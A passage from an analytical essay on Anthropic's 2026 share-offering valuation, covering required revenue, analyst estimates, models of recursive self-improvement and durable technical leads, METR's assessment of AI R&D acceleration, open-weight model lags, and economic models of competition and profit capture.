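Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to the filing that Nolan describes. By Peterson's formula, at the offering value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need about $2.3 trillion of revenue in year ten in the main case, so its sales would have to grow about 40 percent a year from October's level. With a 10 percent discount rate and a 40 percent cash margin, it would need about $600 billion, or growth of about 22 percent a year. At December's value of $2.1 trillion, it would need about $3.2 trillion in the main case or $850 billion with the other assumptions.

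These figures are somewhat too high, because part of what shareholders own is cash. Morningstar counts $132 billion on Anthropic's balance sheet before the listing. With the $119.5 billion it raised, the company had roughly $250 billion, or a sixth of its $1.5 trillion value. Only the other $1.25 trillion has to come from its operations, so λ is about 0.83, and the required revenue falls to about $1.9 trillion or $490 billion. Any debt would raise the required revenue, since lenders have a claim on the cash before shareholders do.

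A valuation from a private funding round needs a different correction. Investors in such rounds often buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. Peterson notes that applying the preferred price to every share can overstate the company's value. Some of those investors also sell computing to the developer and may accept a high share price because they expect to profit from the sales.

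### What independent analysts think Anthropic is worth

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published a valuation of Anthropic two days after the prospectus. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he valued the company at $1.48 trillion. He assumed that it would have nearly $1 trillion of revenue in 2036 and an operating margin of a little over 27 percent. His revenue estimates ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

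This fits well with Peterson's calculations, in which $1 trillion of revenue in year ten supports a value of about $1.5 trillion at a 10 percent discount rate and a 25 percent cash margin. But Damodaran's operating margin is before tax, and a growing company also has to invest, so his cash margin may be below 25 percent. If so, he must be using a discount rate below 10 percent or faster growth after 2036 to reach a similar value.

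Morningstar valued Anthropic at $92 a share, or $1.7 trillion, and gave the estimate a "Very High" uncertainty rating. Its base case assumes revenue grows 47 percent a year over the five years to 2031. If Anthropic takes in about $53 billion in 2026, revenue would reach about $365 billion in 2031. Morningstar's optimistic case is $188 a share. Its pessimistic case is $25, and assumes that companies adopt AI more slowly and open-weight models take more of the market. Morningstar warned that even the optimistic case could be too low if AI systems greatly speed up research on their successors.

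Other analysts have worked backwards from a price to the revenue needed to justify it. Chan Ahn, in a calculation on the broker Webull's news feed, found that a $2 trillion valuation would require about $725 billion of revenue by 2036. PitchBook (2026), a data company that covers private firms, estimated that the $965 billion price from May would require $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030.

| Analysis | Value | Revenue | Other assumptions |
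|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | About $1 trillion in 2036 | Operating margin just above 27% |
| Morningstar, base case | $1.7 trillion | About $365 billion in 2031 | Revenue grows 47% a year |
| Morningstar, optimistic | $3.4 trillion | About $560 billion in 2031 | Over 60% a year; 12% of software and IT services spending |
| Morningstar, pessimistic | About $0.45 trillion | About $145 billion in 2031 | 22% a year; 3% of the same spending |
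| Ahn | $2 trillion (given) | $725 billion in 2036 | 10% discount rate, 25% cash margin, terminal value of 25 times cash flow |
| PitchBook | $965 billion (given) | $345–450 billion in 2030 | Gross margin of 40–50% |

The Morningstar revenue figures follow from its growth rates and the $53 billion estimate for 2026. They imply that the world would spend a little under $5 trillion on software and IT services in 2031.

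The central estimates are fairly close to the $1.5 trillion offering price, which may make them look more reliable than they are. The analysts all knew what price Anthropic hoped for, and most had six quarters of detailed results. Morningstar's optimistic value is more than seven times its pessimistic one. The December price of $117 is 27 percent above Morningstar's central estimate but well within its range.

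Some experts reject the exercise altogether. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, argues that the inputs to such a valuation matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. The method might work for an electricity utility. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including the ones above. But an investor still has to decide whether to pay $117, and that decision depends on assumptions about future cash flows whether or not they are written down.

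### Choices that change the answer

**The discount rate.** Expected cash flow is an average over good and bad outcomes, but a growth path like Peterson's describes a company that succeeds. Suppose an investor wants an average return of 10 percent a year and thinks the company has a 5 percent chance of failing completely each year. The investor then needs a return of nearly 16 percent a year while the company survives (1.10 divided by 0.95). A discount rate of 15 percent may therefore already allow for failure, in which case multiplying the valuation by the chance of success would count the risk twice. An investor who discounts at 10 percent should first average the bad outcomes into the cash flows.

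Peterson cites a report that Anthropic's gross margin was above 80 percent in September, before marketplace fees and model training. That figure is little help in judging whether the company could keep 25 percent of its revenue as free cash flow. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) argue that a $2 trillion valuation would be hard to justify, in large part because of Anthropic's future spending commitments.

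Peterson finds that Anthropic needs $815 billion of revenue with a five-year forecast, compared with $1.47 trillion with a ten-year one. But to reach $815 billion in five years, it has to grow 77 percent a year, and its growth then has to drop immediately to 2 percent. A short forecast doesn't suit a company that will probably still be growing quickly when the forecast ends.

Many analysts value the years after their forecast at a multiple of the final forecast year's cash flow, called the terminal multiple. Ahn used 25, while Peterson's formula gives only 12.75 at the same 10 percent discount rate. This is why Ahn gets a required revenue of $725 billion for a $2 trillion company, while Peterson's method, with the same discount rate and cash margin, gives about $1.35 trillion. A multiple of 25 is right at a 10 percent discount rate only if cash flow grows about 5.8 percent a year forever,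 or much faster for some years before slowing. When Ahn raises the discount rate to 13 percent, the required revenue rises to about $950 billion, which suggests that the multiple stayed at 25. Permanent growth would then have to be about 8.7 percent a year, and the company would eventually outgrow the world economy.

**Multiples of near-term results.** Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, offers a calculator that multiplies 2028 revenue by a profit margin and by the multiple of profit that investors pay. With revenue of $195 billion, the middle of Anthropic's reported forecast, a margin of 25 percent and a multiple of 30, Anthropic would be worth about $1.46 trillion. At a multiple of 20, it would be worth $975 billion. These are 2028 values, so an investor who wants a return of 15 percent a year for the two years until then should pay at most about $1.1 trillion today, even at the higher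 multiple.

Bankers and investors used a similar shortcut for the listing, applying multiples to the revenue forecast for 2028. Outlook Business notes that looking two years ahead is unusual. Doing so makes the price look far more ordinary, since $1.5 trillion is 42 times Anthropic's revenue over the past year but less than 8 times its forecast for 2028. The multiple usually comes from the prices of similar companies, so if investors are overpaying for all AI shares, the resulting valuation will be too high as well.

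**The number of shares.** Dividing Morningstar's $1.7 trillion valuation by the 13.2 billion issued shares gives $129 a share instead of $92. This mistake would have made the shares look cheap at $117 in December.

**The size of the market.** Anthropic planned to tell investors that its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion, Fortune (2026) reported in August. A market's size is not evidence that a company will win any particular share of it. Even 2 percent of this market would be $600 billion, enough to justify the offering price on favourable assumptions, but a valuation that assumes this share needs separate evidence for it.

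We can also fix both the price and the growth, then solve for the return. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, considers someone who buys shares at a $2 trillion valuation and holds them for ten years. If Anthropic's revenue is about $82 billion next year and then grows at the pace of Alphabet's best decade, the buyer earns 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than the 5 percent or so on American government bonds. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, the return is 11.4 to 13.9 percent a year. Both revenue figures are consistent with the prospectus, depending on whether the third quarter's slowdown continues.

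### What investors might believe

Anthropic could justify its listing price by selling access alone, but only if it grew 22 to 40 percent a year for a decade from an already very large base, kept at least a quarter of its revenue as cash, and held that position long after 2036. Growth of 22 percent would be enough only if its margin also exceeded ServiceNow's and investors accepted a return of 10 percent a year.

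The price doesn't show whether Anthropic's shareholders expect this, because investors with different expectations could all pay $83. One may expect $600 billion of revenue at high margins. Another may expect much less from access and count on income from drugs or other products. A third may buy mainly for a small chance of superintelligence. Peterson therefore uses the announced prices as targets for a calculation and makes no claim about what investors actually expect.

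Some buyers may have no forecast for 2036. Before the listing, Damodaran predicted that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI on figures such as run-rate revenue, without valuing their cash flows. Only about 6 percent of the fully diluted shares were on sale to the public. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan. When so few shares are available, a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers can set the price for the whole company. The shares rose about 40 percent from the offering price in under three weeks, and it is hard to believe that reasonable forecasts of Anthropic's cash flow after 2036 improved by that much.

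## Check whether a technical lead would last

Someone who buys Anthropic shares for a small chance of superintelligence needs the company to build it first and then stay ahead. So far, leads in AI have been short. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored about as high as the best closed model of three months earlier. People who expect future leads to last longer mostly point to recursive self-improvement. They argue that once AI does much of a developer's research, the developer may improve its models faster than anyone can copy them.

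### How better models speed up research

A developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so its researchers can test more ideas. Some of those ideas let the developer train a better model on the same chips. The better model then does more of the research on its successor.

Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. A commenter on an essay by Kwa about Anthropic's researchers points out that if coding takes half their time and nothing can replace the other half, even instant coding can at most double their output. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, which faster coding doesn't provide.

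Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more work AI has to help researchers get done to double a developer's overall progress. Progress comes from more computing and from better methods. If better methods normally provide 60 percent of it and computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers today would have to get about ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, but self-reports are weak evidence of how much time a tool saves.

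### When a gap between two developers widens

A simple equation shows when the loop strengthens itself:

$$g = k\,C^{p}A^{s}$$

Here A is a developer's efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing, and g is the yearly growth rate of A. C is the computing the developer has for research, p is how strongly extra computing helps, and k is a constant. Better AI does more research, which raises the exponent s, but the remaining ideas get harder to find, which lowers it. With a fixed amount of computing, progress speeds up if s is above zero and slows down if it is below.

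Now suppose there are two developers, and call the gap between them D, the logarithm of the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's. For small gaps, D changes roughly like this:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = (s\,g-\ell)\,D + c$$

The leader's better AI researchers widen the gap at the rate sg. Knowledge leaking to the follower narrows it at the rate ℓ. The last term, c, is the extra growth the leader gets from more computing power.

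In the following invented cases, the leader starts out 50 percent more efficient, both developers have the same computing power, and s is 0.25. At the normal pace, efficiency doubles every six months.

| Pace of progress | Time for leaks alone to halve the gap | Leader's advantage after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | One year | 22% |
| Twice normal | One year | 50% |
| Three times normal | One year | 125% |
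| Twice normal | Six months | 11% |

Leaks that close a gap at the normal pace of progress only hold it steady at twice that pace, and at three times that pace the gap widens. But AI could also help followers copy faster, as in the last row.

Extra computing can keep a leader ahead without making its lead grow indefinitely. If the leader in the first row has a third more computing and p is 0.5, its advantage settles at about 78 percent. It would stay ahead for as long as it kept the extra computing.

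### RAND's model of an early lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models competition between two economies in a similar way. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, their hardware and, in some versions, their other capital. Better AI leads to wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

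When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, two equations describe the gaps in quality (x) and use (z):

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z \qquad \Delta\dot{z} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

A dot means the yearly change. If λ is negative, the gap fades on its own as the follower catches up. β measures how much quality improves with wider use, and ρ measures how much use widens with better quality. A lead can become durable in two ways. First, the quality gap can feed itself strongly enough that the gaps no longer fade overall, as in an intelligence explosion. The second way, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel, requires only that β times ρ exceed λx times λz.

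Suppose λx is −0.14, so that the quality gap would halve in five years if left alone, and λz is −0.2. The product of λx and λz is 0.028. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.028, so the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is more than 0.028, so the lead grows even though each gap would fade by itself.

A shortage of hardware makes a lead harder to sustain, because the leader can't use its AI more widely until it has more chips. The lead can still grow if the leader can buy chips fast enough with its income from AI. Suppose each unit of the income gap adds 0.05 a year to the hardware gap, which otherwise fades at 0.2 a year. In the same example, β then has to exceed 0.42 for the lead to grow, so the lead that grew when β was 0.2 would now fade.

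Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is enough to make a lead last but isn't necessary. This is convincing as a claim about what could happen, but the model can't show how likely it is. There is no historical evidence for β or ρ, so Sytsma draws each at random between 0 and 1. With plentiful hardware, about 65 percent of draws make the lead grow even at the fastest rates of fading the report considers. How often leads last in the simulations therefore depends heavily on the chosen ranges. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

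The same feedback exists between companies, since customers' use of a model can help its developer improve it and revenue pays for chips. But gaps between companies probably close faster than gaps between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI can rent chips from the same owners, hire each other's staff and win each other's customers. A company that falls behind can also raise money from people who expect it to recover or, like Google, pay for research out of an older business, while a country that falls behind has less income to invest. However, a company can keep its methods secret more easily than a whole economy can.

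### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence of the loop's current strength comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

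METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

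METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of progress in methods and details of the bottlenecks, so readers must rely on METR's judgement for the main conclusion. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes rivals could use what it knows.

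Anthropic also has a formal threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended version on November 10, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

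### Why faster progress isn't the same as a growing lead

A lead grows only if the leader improves faster than its rivals, and METR studied one company. When it included models from all developers, progress was 1.4 times the earlier rate. Suppose that in one year Anthropic makes progress that would have taken 1.9 years at the earlier rate, while a rival makes 1.4 years' worth. Anthropic's lead then grows by half a year of progress at the earlier rate, which the rival needs about four months to make up. If the rival also makes 1.9 years' worth, the lead doesn't grow.

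The comparison is uncertain in both directions. The 1.4 figure includes Anthropic's own models, so the other developers may have been slower than 1.4. But it probably leaves out most of the other developers' unreleased models, which would make them look slower than they are. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

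The prospectus gives another reason for doubt. According to Mowshowitz, the company warns that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which is its core plan. But a company that needs this to avoid losing must expect its rivals to have it too. In that case, companies need recursive self-improvement to stay competitive, and it doesn't by itself give any of them a lead.

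Faster research hasn't always made Anthropic's products better than its rivals' either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a weak third quarter in 2026, when users disliked several Opus models. That quarter falls within METR's period of rapid progress.

### How rivals catch up

Distillation lets a follower learn from a stronger model's answers and skip much of the leader's trial and error. Ten billion tokens of answers from Fable 5.1 would cost $500,000 at its price of $50 per million tokens, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested distillation by training a fairly small model on answers from its own, much larger R1. The small model solved 73 percent of the problems from a hard mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

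A follower still needs computing power and skilled staff, and a model trained only on a stronger model's answers rarely matches all of its abilities. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a follower can't use it to copy a model that the developer keeps private.

Published research helps even rivals who have no access. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that public technical reports describe the main techniques that made DeepSeek's models cheap to train. One technique uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Grogan infers from R1's reported training cost of under $6 million that training large models gives no lasting advantage, but that figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Grogan also wrote in March 2026 that open models had already matched commercial ones on most tasks, but they were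 still behind on broad tests in December.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it had overtaken OpenAI in sales. Trade-secret law prohibits departing staff from taking documents or code, but they still remember which approaches worked and which failed.

Chip suppliers have reasons to serve more than one developer. Google and SpaceX supply Anthropic and compete with it, and Microsoft supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. This makes it hard for a leading developer to buy up all the capacity, but the leader could also lose capacity it relies on. SpaceX, for example, can end its contract with Anthropic at short notice.

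### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. On December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

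Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag then grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Measuring it only on release days therefore makes open models look closer than they usually are. Raschka's method also understates the lag when closed models improve in large jumps. If they go from 300 to 340 in one release, an open model that scores 301 counts as having matched the 340 model.

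Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI has its own index, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, and Dborin's *Prediction* averages 18 tests. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | One index, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
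| Epoch AI | One index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows matter most because they report private tests, and developers can train towards public ones, knowingly or not. The private results suggest that the real lag may be about twice the headline figures, though still under a year.

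It is hard to find a trend in how far open-source models lag behind the leading ones. SemiAnalysis finds that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimates that the same DeepSeek model was almost ten months behind, and that the lag had fallen to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in an earlier analysis to four.

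Extrapolating from past trends has worked badly. One trend line that Dborin examined showed open models fully catching up with closed ones on December 3, 2026, but Raschka found them 93 days behind on that date. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but there is little reason to trust this forecast more than the earlier one.

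Even a short lead can be valuable if the newest abilities are worth the most. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A frontier developer could do well in such a market even if it were never more than a few months ahead, but it would have to keep releasing better models rather than win once and stay ahead.

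### Changes of leader since 2023

The winner-takes-all claim holds only if the leader also stays ahead of other closed developers, which are often closer behind than the open ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus caught up. OpenAI regained the lead in 2024 with GPT-4o and then o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro topped many rankings in spring 2025, OpenAI responded with GPT-5 in August, and Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook that within about three months. In 2026 Anthropic has had the longest recent lead. On the index Raschka uses, its Fable models set new highs in June and September and still led in December.

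The lead in revenue has changed hands less often. OpenAI was far ahead until early 2026, with annualised sales more than twice Anthropic's at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic would have needed about nine months to catch up. It took less than five, and by August its annualised sales were about one and a half times OpenAI's. The two companies count marketplace sales differently, but the difference is too small to explain Anthropic's lead. Google doesn't report comparable figures for its models.

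The most successful AI company of 2023 to 2025 lost its revenue lead within months, despite its famous brand and hundreds of millions of users. But the same three companies have stayed at or near the front for most of this time. This record is much more consistent with a small group staying ahead than with one company doing so. An investor who pays for lasting dominance by Anthropic is betting that this pattern will change.

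### Why catching up could become harder

The published lags compare released models, so a leader could be much further ahead in private than in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and no lasting acceleration, while the internal models show a faster pace. A leader could also stop selling its best model so that rivals could not distil it, but it would then need another way to earn money from the model.

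Closed developers already hide most of the reasoning that their models write before answering. Imitators see only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so they learn less from each query. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on user feedback as another possible advantage. A company with millions of paying users gets far more of this feedback than a developer whose models run on other people's computers. In Sytsma's terms, this advantage would raise β. Publishing less research would also slow the leaks, and Anthropic's redactions suggest how much a leader may now withhold.

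Computing could become more concentrated too. Todd points out that more revenue pays for more computing, which helps produce better models. If Anthropic keeps growing faster than its rivals, it can outbid them for chips. So far investors have also been willing to pay for rivals' chips, but they might stop if one company seemed certain to win.

AI that speeds up its own development could widen the leader's advantage faster than rivals can copy its advances. To find an upper limit, Sytsma assumes that AI makes the leader's software improve four times as fast while the follower's pace stays the same. If half of software progress matters for overall quality and a quarter of the extra speed survives copying, the quality gap grows by about 50 percent a year. With Cotra's range of two to three times, the same calculation gives 18 to 35 percent, so the gap would double every two to four years. That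 would still be slow compared with how often the lead has changed hands since 2023. The calculation also assumes that rivals get no speed-up, which is already doubtful because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own statements also fit a large speed-up.

### What would show that a lead is growing

Open models can stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grows. If progress doubles in speed and the lag stays at three months, the gap doubles. It is therefore better to measure the capability gap itself over several releases. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 index points in 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, compared with 7 points in its earlier analysis. A one-point difference is too small to show that the gap is growing.

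If rivals keep catching up as before, the gap should widen when the leader releases a model and shrink when they respond, without clearly growing from one round to the next. A leader that is pulling away should end each round with a larger gap, especially on secret tests. The comparison should include rivals' spending on computing, because a gap that grows only when the leader buys more chips could close once rivals buy them too.

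The most informative evidence would be the dates on which each developer's best internal model first reached a series of fixed scores on secret tests. Suppose two developers had similar computing power, but the second reached one score two months after its rival, the next score four months after, and the third eight months after. It would then be hard to deny that the leader's advantage was helping it get further ahead. METR has seen internal scores at Anthropic, but nobody has published comparable dates for two frontier developers.

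## Check whether a lead would bring large profits

The third premise of the winner-takes-all claim is that a developer that keeps getting further ahead can turn its lead into profit. Whether it can depends largely on what customers could buy instead.

### One market, three kinds of competition

Suppose it costs any developer $1 to serve a million tokens, including chip rental. Customers buy nothing at $13 per million tokens, and each dollar off that price adds a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion) to yearly sales.

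A sole seller earns the most by charging $7 per million tokens. It sells six quadrillion tokens a year at a profit of $6 per million, earning $36 billion. At a price of $6 or $8, it would earn $35 billion.

In the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, a few firms each decide how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all the output. With three firms, each serves three quadrillion tokens, the price is $4, and each earns $9 billion. If one firm served four quadrillion, the price would fall to $3 and that firm would earn only $8 billion, so no firm gains by expanding.

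The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who reviewed Cournot's book in 1883, assumed instead that firms choose prices. If their products are identical and they all have spare capacity, whoever charges slightly less wins every customer. The firms undercut one another until the price reaches $1 and nobody makes a profit.

| Market | Price per million tokens | Combined profit | Profit of each firm | Customers' gain |
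|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | $7 | $36 billion | $36 billion | $18 billion |
| Two firms choosing capacity | $5 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| Three firms choosing capacity | $4 | $27 billion | $9 billion | $40.5 billion |
| Five firms choosing capacity | $3 | $20 billion | $4 billion | $50 billion |
| Firms undercutting on price | $1 | $0 | $0 | $72 billion |

The customers' gain is what the tokens are worth to them minus what they pay. The profits are before research spending. If each firm spent $10 billion a year on research, three competing firms would all lose money, while a sole seller would have $26 billion left.

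The right model depends partly on how many chips the firms have. If three firms can each serve only three quadrillion tokens, none gains by charging less than $4, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. This shortage of computing capacity protects their profits. If each firm could serve the whole market, they would have a strong incentive to undercut one another, which could wipe out their profits.

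In late 2024 the market looked closer to Bertrand's model. Korinek and Vipra (2024) noted in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers and their best models were close substitutes. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's top model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was keeping more than half of its revenue after serving costs, which doesn't fit Bertrand's model. But capacity was scarce then, and developers have since ordered much more.

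A leader can also make money while its rivals sell at cost. If every customer values the leader's tokens at $2 more per million than the next-best model's, it can charge $3 while the others charge $1, and it earns $24 billion. If a rival closes half the gap, the leader's profit falls to $12 billion, even though AI is no less useful. The leader could set its price as if it had no rivals only if its advantage were at least $12 per million tokens. Superintelligence might have an advantage that large over anything else on sale, though no model has had one so far.

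### Amodei's comparison with cloud computing

Amodei expects AI to end up with "three, maybe four" large companies, as cloud computing has. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. He said AI has weaker network effects but very high costs of entry. A newcomer with $100 billion would also need rare skills, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. Amodei cited Cournot's model of competition among a few firms and predicted margins that are neither astronomical nor zero.

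The cloud business fits this description fairly well. The three largest providers had 63 percent of the market in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a study of concentration in AI's supply chain. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of about $40 billion on $108 billion of sales in 2024, a margin of 37 percent. Google's cloud division, the third largest, had a margin of about 14 percent.

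However, cloud customers have trouble leaving because their data and software are already there, whereas businesses have moved billions of dollars of AI spending between developers within a month. Amodei answered that AI models differ from one another more than clouds do. Patel objected that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, so developers would have to keep improving forever to stay profitable. He also pointed out that new AI methods spread unusually fast.

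Amodei conceded that if AI systems can build AI models themselves, the skills that keep newcomers out may stop being scarce. He thought this would commoditise "the whole economy at once", since no company would then have much protection. This is a serious problem for the winner-takes-all claim, because the superintelligence that is supposed to make the leader rich could also remove a barrier that protects it, though chips would still be a barrier.

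Even in Amodei's version, profits depend on predicting demand correctly. In his simplified example, the industry spends $100 billion a year on computing, uses half of that computing to serve customers, and earns $150 billion from them, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers paid a third less, the profit would disappear. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that a slight miscalculation in spending could sink Anthropic.

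In the three-firm example, each firm earns a quarter of what a sole seller would. An investor who accepts Amodei's forecast shouldn't also value Anthropic as the only winner.

### Whether customers would wait for lower prices

Even a sole seller may be unable to charge a monopoly price if customers expect the price to fall. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that the seller of a durable good competes with its own future prices. Suppose a company sells permanent copies of a program, and each copy costs nothing to make. Ten customers would pay up to $100 each, and ten others up to $40. The company could take in $1,000 by charging $100, then another $400 by cutting the price to $40. But if the first ten customers expect that cut, they may wait for it instead of paying $100.

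The first ten customers can predict the price cut. If the company can change its price quickly, they lose almost nothing by waiting, so they won't pay much more than $40, and the company takes in only about $800. The Coase conjecture is that when some customers would pay barely more than cost, the price falls almost to cost right away.

Metered inference mostly avoids this problem because it is a service, which works like renting, one of the solutions Coase proposed. A company that needs a bug fixed today can't wait until next year to buy tokens, and it will need more tokens tomorrow. The customers who pay the most keep coming back, so the developer has less reason to cut its price for everyone else.

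The conjecture fits one-off jobs better. Suppose it costs $1 million in tokens to convert a company's old records, which would then save the company $200,000 a quarter. If the price falls 47 percent a quarter, as Epoch AI estimates for a fixed level of capability, waiting one quarter cuts the price by $470,000 and loses only $200,000 in savings. After two quarters the job costs about $281,000, and waiting again would cut the price by only $132,000, so the company goes ahead. The developer receives about 28 percent of the original price. Competition and better technology push the price down in this example, but the customer has the same reason to wait as in the conjecture.

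Downloadable models are durable goods in the full sense, since customers can keep using a copy without paying the developer again. Rapid growth in the use of closed models suggests that most of their customers don't wait.

### How much innovators have kept

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation combines two others. According to NBER's summary, he estimated from American nonfarm business data for 1948 to 2001 that innovators keep about 7 percent of the gain in the first year, and that this share erodes at 20 percent a year. If the gain itself lasts forever, the share kept over its whole life is roughly

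$$\text{share kept}=\alpha\,\frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

where α is the starting share, λ is the rate of erosion and r is the discount rate. A discount rate of about 9 percent gives Nordhaus's 2.2 percent.

The same formula shows how AI might differ:

| Starting share | Erosion | Share kept over time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% a year (Nordhaus) | 2.2% |
| 40% | 20% a year | 12% |
| 40% | Half lost every six months | 2.4% |
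| 40% | 2% a year | 33% |

A frontier developer might start with a much larger share than Nordhaus's average innovator, because it rents out its model and keeps the workings secret. But if it loses half that share every six months, as it could with a short lead, it ends up with almost the same 2.4 percent. A developer would therefore gain far more from a lasting lead than from a high starting price.

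The 2.4 percent applies to a single improvement, and a developer can keep making new ones. A developer could also become very rich on a small share if AI creates enough value. A $2 trillion valuation might require developers to receive $1.2 trillion a year after ten years without cash. At 2.4 percent, AI would have to create about $50 trillion a year for them to receive that much.

Nordhaus also applied his estimates to the internet companies of the late 1990s. He could justify a rise of about $400 billion in their value, only a fifteenth of the actual rise. He suspected that these companies kept even less than the average share of the value they created, because imitators followed quickly and information costs little to copy, both of which are also true of AI.

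### Who owns what the customer also needs

The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that when rivals can copy an invention, the profit often goes to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and service. One of his examples was the CT scanner. The British company EMI invented the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973, but left the business within about eight years. Competitors such as General Electric already had the sales staff and engineers that hospitals relied on.

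Suppose an assistant on a phone would earn the phone's maker $100 million a year with the best AI model and $90 million with the second best. The phone maker should pay at most $10 million a year more for the best model, because that is how much more it would earn by using it. If no other model worked, the developer could charge far more.

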